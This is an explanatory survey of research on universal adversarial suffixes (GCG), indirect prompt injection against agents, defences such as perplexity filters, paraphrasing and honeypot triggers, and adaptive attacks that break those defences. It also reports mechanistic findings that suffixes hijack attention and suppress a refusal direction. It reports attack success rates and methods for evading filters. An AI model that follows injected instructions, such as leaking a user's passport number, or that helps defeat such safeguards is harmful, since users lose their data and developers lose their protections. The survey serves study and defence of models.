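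The third defence, *retokenisation*, splits some tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". It was weaker, cutting the attack's success rate on Vicuna only to 52 percent and not helping on Falcon. With retokenisation, Vicuna also answered 11 percent of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6 percent, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse only normally tokenised requests. An adapted attack that used single characters separated by spaces did little or no better than the original suffix, but this was only one simple attempt.

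### Attackers who know the defence

Better searches soon made the perplexity filter easier to evade. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a product review. The researchers added an optimised string to these instructions and compared strings made without regard to the defence with strings made to beat it. The table gives success rates in percent on two agents.

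| Defence | Agent | Ordinary string | Adapted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8 | 54 |

The filter detected 65 percent of ordinary strings but only about 1 percent of adapted ones, which a different search built from likely words. The attackers had full access to the agent and the defence. They optimised a separate string for each of 100 test cases, so the strings were not universal.

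In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for universal triggers, single texts that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number, and measured success on 500 held-out conversations. One search added random tokens to an instruction, and another wrote its triggers entirely in natural language. Against a filter set to flag 1 percent of harmless texts, the best natural-language trigger still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. On an earlier Gemini model, the same kind of filter caught 75 percent of the random-token triggers and none of the natural-language ones.

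Paraphrasing cut the random-token attack's success rate to 18 percent but left the natural-language attack's at 77 percent. When the researchers repeated the searches with the paraphraser in place, the random-token rate fell to 5 percent and the natural-language rate rose to 95 percent. A natural-language trigger is an instruction, and a faithful paraphrase preserves it. Such a trigger can't make the model's response correct, as a fluent phrase in a film review can, because the user never asked the model to send the passport number to a stranger.

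A defence that ignored the trigger's wording did much better. Shi and colleagues had a separate model check whether Gemini's response made sense given the user's request, without showing it the untrusted text. The most successful adapted trigger worked only 3 percent of the time. The researchers caution that classifiers like this one may do worse on multi-step attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences, most with success rates above 90 percent, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Those papers had tested only fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches that took no account of the defence. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) examines a different use of paraphrasing, in which a system rewords the user's query before looking up documents. This typically reduced the chance of an attacker's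 document reaching the top five results by less than 10 percent, and an attacker who anticipated the rewording regained the loss.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand attackers who know its design and have ample computing power. Jain and colleagues are more lenient, arguing that companies can keep their filters secret and that a filter is useful if it makes attacks much more expensive, even if it can be broken. The cost argument is weaker for universal triggers, because a trigger found in one search can be used to attack many people. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful trigger against Gemini 2.0 without defences at under $10.

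### Bait for the search

DARCY, the defence that Le and colleagues designed for text classifiers, makes use of the trigger search itself. The defender plants triggers in the model for the attacker to find, much as security teams set up fake computers, called honeypots, to attract intruders:

1. For each label, choose several bait words.
2. Put them in front of training texts that have other labels, relabel these copies with the bait's label, and train the classifier on the copies together with the original texts.
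3. Train a detector to recognise, from the output of the classifier's last layer, when a text contains bait or something similar.

The bait is then an easy way to lower the attacker's loss, so the search tends to return the bait words or close neighbours. Against attackers unaware of the bait, DARCY detected up to 99 percent of attacks and in most cases flagged fewer than 2 percent of harmless texts. The classifier's ordinary performance changed by no more than about a point. A simpler detector, trained on triggers the defender found by attacking the model in advance, did about as well on three of the four datasets.

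Le and colleagues also tested DARCY against attackers who knew more about the defense. Some skipped the 20 most promising candidates at each step to avoid the bait. When DARCY protected recurrent classifiers with five bait words per label, it still caught 88 percent or more of these attacks. Other attackers built their own copy of the detector. This reduced detection almost to zero when each label had one bait word, but using ten restored it to more than 98 percent. Attackers with access to the real detector greatly reduced detection regardless of the number of bait words.

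Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, developed an attack for that last situation. Their search keeps only triggers that leave the detector's output close to its output on harmless text, then picks the most damaging. On one film-review dataset, DARCY had caught 99.5 percent of ordinary attacks on a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, but it caught only 1.7 percent of the new ones. The new attacks cut the network's accuracy from 76 percent to under 1 percent. Peng and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their algorithm checks every candidate against the detector, so it needs more access than that term suggests. Adding more bait doesn't solve the problem, because 50 bait words cut the network's accuracy on ordinary text by about 35 percent.

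### Retraining on triggers

A defender can also train the model to ignore triggers, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did with partial success. They took the improvement as a sign that the weakness came from the training data rather than the model. But they retrained on triggers that make the classifier label negative reviews as positive, and many of those triggers are open praise, so the retraining may have partly taught the classifier to disregard praise at the start of a review.

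Peng and colleagues tested their attack against three methods that train a classifier on small worst-case changes to its word embeddings, without using any triggers. On sentences labelled subjective or objective, these methods raised a recurrent classifier's accuracy under attack from 8 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. BERT's accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 49 percent to about 44 percent.

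Google trained Gemini 2.5 on conversations that contained successful triggers, paired with responses that ignored them. The success rate of a large set of triggers optimised against Gemini 2.0 dropped from 92 to 18 percent. Shi and colleagues then searched for new triggers against Gemini 2.5. The table shows success rates in percent for the best trigger of each kind.

| Tool under attack | Kind of trigger | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
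|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Email | Natural language | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Calendar | Random tokens | 98.6 | 0 |
| Calendar | Natural language | 100 | 94.6 |

After training, the nonsense triggers almost never worked, even for the calendar tool, which the training data had left out. Natural-language triggers for the calendar still worked almost as well as before, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 is also better at following instructions. Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced their success rate to 6.2 percent.

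## Universal suffixes for chat models, and the test of whether they transfer

GPT-2 would continue almost any text, but developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues adapted the 2019 search to find fixed strings that stop these models from refusing. The string goes after the user's request, so researchers usually call it a *suffix*. The nonsense suffixes that Jain and colleagues tried to filter out came from this search.

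A successful attack on a chat model is easier to interpret than one on a sentiment classifier, because adding a phrase to a positive review can actually make the review mixed. Zou and colleagues point out that no added phrase should get a chat model to explain how to build a bomb.

### What changed from the 2019 search

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help and restating the request. They found that a model that starts this way tends to go on and comply. The full text of a harmful answer is a poor target because it fixes one wording out of many and fits only one request. Targeting only a first word of agreement would be less reliable, since the model might be agreeing to an instruction in the suffix to ignore the request and tell a joke.

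Write $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th harmful request, $y^{(j)}$ for the agreeable opening that restates it, and $p_m$ for the probabilities given by model $m$. The search looks for the suffix $t$ that minimises

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{j}-\log p_m\big(y^{(j)}\mid x^{(j)};t\big)$$

Adding up over requests is meant to make the suffix universal, and adding up over models is meant to make it transfer.

As in 2019, the gradient produces a shortlist of replacement tokens, and the search then checks candidates on the true loss. The 2019 search went through the positions from left to right, and AutoPrompt, a related method from 2020, picked one position in advance at each step. The new method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tests candidates from across all positions at each step and makes the single replacement that gives the lowest loss. If the best swap at the first position would lower the loss by 0.1 and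 the best at the seventh by 0.9, AutoPrompt might still pick the first position, whereas GCG makes the swap at the seventh if it is among the candidates tested.

This seemingly minor change had a large effect on difficult tasks. GCG made the open chat model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful sentence for 88 percent of the target sentences, compared with 25 percent for AutoPrompt, when both tested the same number of candidates per step. On Meta's chat model Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57 and 3 percent.

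GCG also starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by optimising on all the requests from the start.

Some of the suffixes are partly readable. One includes an instruction to repeat the first sentence after a word of agreement, which is close to the goal of the search, even though the search started from an arbitrary string.

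### Success on the models used in the search

The paper's best-known figure, 99 out of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, comes from optimising a separate suffix for each request, so it doesn't measure universality. To test that, the researchers optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 held-out ones. The Vicuna suffix worked on 98 percent of the held-out requests, and a suffix optimised the same way on Llama 2 worked on 84 percent.

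Strangely, the universal suffix for Llama 2 did better than the suffixes made for single requests, which worked only 56 percent of the time. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, where they tested four open models, including the same version of Llama 2. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each model, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. The outcome evidently depends a good deal on how each search happens to go, so it is hard to generalise from the result for any one suffix.

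### Success on other companies' models

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long suffix, then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
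|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of the four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

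The paper's introduction reports attack success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent on PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4.

In the last row, the attacker may try four suffixes on each request, so the results don't measure a single universal trigger. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies per suffix and counted a success if any of them complied, so the 66 percent figure is based on up to 32 replies per request. The strongest result for one fixed string is the joined suffix on GPT-3.5, which worked on almost 80 percent of new requests. On GPT-4, no single suffix worked on more than about a third.

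Extra attempts can raise a success rate even without an attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if any attempt produced a harmful reply. On Vicuna, the rate was 58 percent with five attempts and 98 percent with 80. On GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, it rose only from 7 to 11 percent. A suffix's success rate over several attempts should therefore be compared with the rate for the same number of attempts without the suffix.

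Zou and colleagues suspected that their choice of source models helped the attack on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. The entailment models of 2019 also shared training data, and triggers transferred well between them. The attack's low success rate on Claude 2 may be partly due to a content filter that seemed to screen requests in the chat interface but not in the API.

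Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In a run on Vicuna and Guanaco, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the source models never went back up. The suffix was apparently overfitting to the source models, as the 2019 question-answering triggers had overfit to theirs.

### A retest on 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how consistently GCG suffixes transfer. "Universal" in the title means successful on many models. They later renamed the paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

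They repeated the search on Vicuna-7B, on both sizes of Vicuna, and on both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco together. They ran it three times for each of these combinations, or *ensembles*, and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. Their measure was the gain over the rate without a suffix:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

This matters for models that often comply anyway. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful replies to 32 percent of one set of requests with no suffix. If a suffix raised that to 40 percent, the raw rate would look impressive, but the gain would be only 8 percentage points.

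The suffixes transferred to some models, including MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but only from some of the ensembles. On Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B, the mean gain was zero. These tests used the same 25 requests as the search, which should have made success easier.

Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes on the resistant models themselves. These didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, partly because the search often failed on its own target. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B produced an average gain of only 4 points there, and two of the three optimised on both sizes together produced no harmful replies from either model. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and many had not converged. A suffix that barely works on its source model provides little evidence about transfer, so the failure from 7B to 13B is more informative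 than the failure from 13B to 7B.

### Preference training and fine-tuning

The developers of the most resistant models had all used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones, often according to human ratings. Six of the 13 models had received this kind of safety training. Developers of most of the others had relied on *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

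Two fine-tuned models can refuse harmful requests about equally often but differ greatly in how well they resist adversarial suffixes. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, on replies written by Meta's finished chat model. Across five sets of harmful requests with no suffix added, the new model gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2 percent, compared with 0 percent for Meta's model. But GCG reached a high success rate on the new model within the first few steps, while Meta's model was much harder to attack.

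This pair is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because both started from the same base model. But their training data differed in amount and kind, so the experiment doesn't isolate preference optimisation as the cause. There are also exceptions. Suffixes failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5, which had not received preference-based safety training, but did transfer to GPT-3.5, which Meade and colleagues class as preference-trained.

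Suffixes found on Vicuna may transfer to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT replies. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by building similar imitations of other models. Meade and colleagues included their Llama 2 imitation among 21 sources of suffixes, and even the best source produced almost no transfer to Meta's chat model. In this case, at least, training on a model's replies was not enough to make suffixes transfer to it.

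On fine-tuned models, the suffixes were universal in the usual sense of working across different requests. Four such models responded more strongly to 25 unseen requests than to the 25 used in the search, and the suffixes also worked on requests about other subjects, such as hate speech.

### How far the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the 2023 results. When they used the original requests and scoring method, they got similar success rates on four open models, with higher rates on two of them. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The different conclusions must come mainly from what each team tested and how it scored the responses.

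One difference is how the papers judge success. The 2023 paper counts a reply as a success if it makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which may require human judgement. For automatic scoring, the researchers checked replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. Meade and colleagues considered this check brittle and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. In one of their examples, a user asks Starling how to steal from a shop, and with a suffix the model gives advice on avoiding theft. The visible part of this harmless reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases, so a phrase check could count it as a success. The check can also miss a harmful answer, because the list includes "illegal", a word such an answer might contain.

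Evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that checking how replies begin gave much higher success rates than asking GPT-4o to judge them, on every model tested. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that a trained judge gave rates comparable to phrase matching. The version of Llama 3 that Ball and colleagues used as a judge agreed with people 98.65 percent of the time, so a general chat model can also judge accurately.

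The choice of requests probably matters less for transfer. In the 2023 collection, 25 of the roughly 500 requests contained the word "bomb", and Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset. Near-duplicates make held-out requests resemble those used in the search, so they would mostly inflate the measure of universality. They don't explain why a suffix works on one model and fails on another.

The choice of target models matters more. The 2023 suffixes succeeded nearly every time on the open model Pythia-12B, but so did a plain instruction to begin by agreeing, which suggests that Pythia offered little resistance. The retest included several models with much stronger safety training. Both studies tested Llama 2. The 2023 abstract lists it among the models that produced harmful content when given a transferred suffix, whereas the retest found a mean gain of zero on the 7B version. A few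 successes would make the abstract's statement true, so even here the conflict may be small.

Finally, results vary greatly between searches. Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 test of universality using phrase matching and three suffixes per model. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations for the means.

| Model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Retest, best of three | Retest, mean of three |
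|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, used in search | 100 | 96.2 | 88.5 ± 13.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, held out | 98 | 93.3 | 75.8 ± 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, used in search | 88 | 84.6 | 50.0 ± 30.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, held out | 84 | 59.7 | 38.0 ± 19.8 |

For Llama 2, the best suffix scores 35 points higher than the average on the requests used in the search. An attacker cares about the best suffix, since one good string is enough, while the average better describes how reliable the method is.

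Variance does not explain the zeros in the transfer test as easily. The gain is never negative, so the mean is zero only if every suffix in the average has a gain of zero. Three searches could still miss a rare success. If one search in five produced a suffix that transferred, all three would fail about half the time. But the full study produced 63 suffixes from its 21 sources, with almost no transfer to Llama 2 7B or the resistant Starling model.

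Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find a transferable suffix for these models, so one may still exist. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, which may not be the one that transfers best, since Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline late in their search. An attacker who can query the target could test many suffixes and keep whichever works. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes for the same model varied widely in strength, and that suffixes from the better-defended Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse.

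Later figures for GPT-3.5 can depend heavily on the method of counting. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 15.5 percent of requests. Luo and Han report 99 percent, but they allowed 15 attempts per request, and plain requests already reached 56 percent.

### Fixed suffixes against newer models

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, avoided the problem of judging replies. They attacked agents through text such as emails, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for example by sending a message. They used GCG to find strings to place around the instruction on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the strings on seven other models, including only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. The table gives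 success rates for strings optimised across many tasks.

| Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in search) | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, unlike the suffixes for Llama 2, but largely failed on other companies' models. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose, because these strings had to make an agent follow a planted instruction rather than overcome a refusal. GCG may also be a weak search method for this task, since choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradient, and attacks written in ordinary language by another model did better. Against GPT-5, such ordinary-language attacks succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts, but one version succeeded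 at least once on 30 percent of the task combinations.

Luo and Han tested 100 harmful requests with and without transferred GCG suffixes, allowing 15 attempts for each request. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 | 42 |
| Llama 3 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |

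The suffixes gave attackers a small advantage against GPT-4o and none against Claude Sonnet 4, where the difference of three requests is small enough to be chance. The Llama 2 figure is far above the mean gain of zero in the 2024 retest, but the two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, and perhaps suffixes from different sources.

An attacker who has the target's weights doesn't need a suffix that transfers, but success rates still vary widely between models. *AnchorRep* reports that suffixes optimised separately for each request succeeded 77 percent of the time on a Mistral model but 5 percent on Llama-3-8B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives examples of successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and reports that larger models were generally harder to attack.

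The labs now test their models with much more than fixed nonsense strings, which almost never worked on Gemini 2.5 after Google's training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks on its other models. When the researchers saved some of these attacks and replayed them on versions of GPT not used in that training, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Fixed attacks can therefore transfer between related models, even though suffixes from small open models rarely work on leading commercial ones.

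A low success rate for suffixes also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other attacks. In Luo and Han's tests, a method that disguises the harmful request inside a template succeeded on 98 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 60 percent of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 attempts allowed per request.

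## What makes some suffixes work on many requests

A GCG suffix made for one harmful request often works on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimised 1,200 suffixes, each on a single request with no reward for success on others, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

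To find out why some suffixes are much more universal than others, researchers have examined *activations*, the lists of numbers a network computes for each token. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly the suffix influences the activations just before the reply begins. Ball and colleagues made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and measured the direction in which a suffix moves the activations.

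### The last tokens before the reply

A transformer has many layers, and each layer updates the activations of every token. *Attention* is the step in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Each token divides its attention among those tokens, with weights that add up to one.

Software wraps a user's message to a chat model in a *chat template*, fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. Only the closing template tokens separate a suffix at the end of the message from the reply. The suffix can't change the activations of the request, because the request comes first and tokens can't attend to later ones. It can affect the reply indirectly, through the closing template tokens, or directly, when the reply's tokens attend to it.

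Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the route through the template tokens. When they blocked attention from these tokens to the suffix, the attack failed. When they copied the activations at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attempt, the failed attempt often succeeded. The attack therefore depends on what the suffix does to a few tokens that are the same in every conversation, which helps explain how one suffix can work on unrelated requests. Copying did not always work, so these activations don't fully determine the outcome.

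*From Stories to Features* (2026) also found a change at the last template token, before the model had written anything. It compared activations with and without a GCG suffix, using directions that its researchers had labelled with concepts. Across models, the suffixes moved activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. The model may therefore process a nonsense suffix somewhat like coded text, although this interpretation depends on how well the labels describe the directions.

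### How much the suffix dominates

Ben-Tov and colleagues used a *dominance score* to measure how much of the information that attention brings to the template tokens comes from the suffix. In each layer, attention adds a vector to a token's activations. This vector is a sum of contributions, one from each token it attends to. If $c_j$ is the contribution of token $j$ and $S$ is the set of suffix tokens, the suffix's share can be written as

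$$D=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{j\in S}c_j,\ \sum_{j}c_j\big\rangle}{\big\|\sum_{j}c_j\big\|^2}$$

The dot product in the numerator counts only the part of the suffix's contribution that points in the same direction as the total. For example, if the suffix contributes (6, 2) and all other tokens together contribute (2, −2), the total is (8, 0). The suffix's share is then 48/64, or 0.75, and the other tokens' share is 0.25. Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute a very small vector.

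GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree, and the more universal suffixes tended to dominate them more strongly. This is a correlation, but Ben-Tov and colleagues used it to design a defence. Suppressing the suffix's influence inside the model cut attack success by at least half, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The defence is not enough by itself, because a suffix that worked on 60 percent of requests would still work on 30 percent if its success were halved. It also runs inside the model, so only someone who controls the model's computation can use it.

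An *attention sink* is a token that receives far more attention than the others, commonly the first token of a text or a punctuation mark. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix tokens also tend to become sinks, and that weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84 percent.

Attention weights add up to one, so a token that attends more to the suffix has to attend less to something else. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found, across several models and types of attack, that a model attends less to the unsafe part of a request during a jailbreak. Two existing defences that alter the user's message worked better the more they restored this attention.

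### The refusal direction

A suffix that dominates the template tokens could still fail if it moves their activations in an unhelpful direction. For refusal, researchers have a good idea of which direction matters. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

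They call $v$ the *refusal direction*. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

Ball and colleagues used the direction to define three measures. Let $a$ be the activations at the end of a harmful request and $a'$ the activations at the same point with a suffix added.

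- *Refusal connectivity* is $\langle a,v\rangle$, which measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix.
- The *suffix push* is $\langle a,v\rangle-\langle a',v\rangle$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- The *orthogonal shift* is the length of the part of the change $a'-a$ that is perpendicular to $v$.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a suffix moves a request from (8, 1) to (3, 5), the request's refusal connectivity is 8, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

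### What predicts success on other requests

For each model, Ball and colleagues tested each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which pairs would succeed. The regression allowed some requests to be easier to attack and some suffixes to be stronger for reasons the three measures don't capture.

The table shows the results of a regression on all three measures together. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. The last column is the share of variation the measures explain.

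| Model | Parameters | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

The push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. For a typical pair on Qwen, the coefficients imply a 3 percent chance of success when all the measures are average and 39 percent when the push is one standard deviation higher. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance only from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

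By itself, refusal connectivity predicted failure on Vicuna but had no significant effect on the other three models. With the other two measures in the regression, it also predicted failure on Qwen and Llama 2. Including the push may matter because, by these definitions, a request that starts higher stays closer to refusal after the same push. For example, a push of 5 takes one request from 8 to 3 and another from 6 to 1. Requests that start higher may also receive larger pushes, which would hide their disadvantage in a regression without the push. Refusal connectivity varied most across Vicuna's requests, and Ball and colleagues suggest that this spread could explain why the model answers some harmful questions without any suffix.

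The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Considered alone, a larger shift predicted success on all four models. When the analysis also included the push, the shift's effect became smaller on every model except Vicuna, and it became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. A suffix that changes the activations a lot probably moves them both along the refusal direction and perpendicular to it, so the push may account for some of the orthogonal shift's apparent effect.

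Ball and colleagues found that the similarity between a request and the one a suffix was made for explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the suffix's success. They compared the two requests' embeddings, using either the attacked model's own activations or a separate embedding model. Similarity made almost no difference on Vicuna. It had its largest effect on Qwen, where an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of success. The push, also tested by itself, multiplied those odds by 13.

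A suffix's effect depends only weakly on the subject of the request. Universal image patterns are similar, since the "sea lion" pattern largely determined the classifier's scores whatever the photograph showed. But a suffix can't just make the model ignore the request, because the attacker wants an answer to it. A successful suffix has to weaken the refusal while leaving enough information about the request for a relevant reply.

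Many suffixes worked on some requests, and almost none worked on others. A suffix's success rate therefore also depends on which requests a researcher tests it on, and a collection with many easy requests would make every suffix look more universal.

### Stronger and weaker models

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen more often than Qwen's transferred to Llama, and Ball and colleagues describe Llama as the more strongly aligned of the two. Size doesn't explain Llama's greater resistance, because it has only a third as many parameters as Qwen. Having received preference training doesn't explain it either, because both models did, although Meade and colleagues had found such training common among the models that resisted suffixes.

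The asymmetry might arise because more suffixes of any origin work on Qwen, which was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes. It might instead arise because suffixes made against a stronger model are stronger. Separating these explanations would require comparing suffixes from both models on the same target.

When suffixes from Llama 3.2 were used on Qwen, a larger push again predicted success in the regression, and higher refusal connectivity predicted failure. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find any significant effect.

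Similarity between models matters too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each prompt's strength on one model as the average harmfulness of ten replies, then checked how well this predicted the prompt's success on another model. To measure the similarity of two models without involving refusal, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and compared which instructions each model represented close together.

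A prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Most of these jailbreaks were not optimised suffixes, but the result fits the earlier finding that GCG strings for agents worked better within the Qwen family than on other companies' models. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, so their results cannot confirm the asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

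### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts are compatible because dominance measures how much the suffix contributes to the template tokens, while the push measures how far those tokens' activations move away from refusal. A plausible sequence is that the suffix attracts attention, the template tokens take in more from the suffix and less from the request, and their activations move away from the refusal direction.

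Arditi and colleagues observed several of these steps together in one model. A suffix suppressed the refusal direction, and the parts of the model that contribute most to this direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This experiment used only one suffix, so it could not test whether the process explains why some suffixes are more universal than others. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* also traces the effect of the sinks to the refusal direction.

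Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened directly by blocking attention, copying activations and suppressing the suffix's influence, whereas Ball and colleagues' main results are correlations. Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the reply, when it is largely determined whether the model will refuse. A large push may therefore indicate that an attack is succeeding without explaining how the suffix achieved it.

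They also tested refusal connectivity more directly by having Vicuna reword each request in ten ways. Rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewording a request can also change many other things about it, so this test is weaker than adding or removing the direction itself.

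### What remains of the refusal signal

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined which parts of a model an attack affects. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and have separate attention weights. The researchers studied harmful requests that a model refused in plain form but answered when attacked with GCG or one of several other methods. In both Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, they found about 20 heads that supported refusal on plain requests and were suppressed under attack. Most were in the first few layers.

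They then suppressed these heads on harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 99.5 percent of the requests, and Llama 2 to 83.7 percent. When they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen heads, the rates were only 4.0 and 10.2 percent, respectively. Disabling a small part of the model is therefore enough to stop it from refusing, though real attacks may also work in other ways.

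Other heads, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety signals rather than erase them. The signals do get weaker, though. Average activation in the middle layers was 28 percent lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 44 percent lower in Llama 2. These averages ignore sign, so they don't distinguish activity that supports refusal from activity that opposes it.

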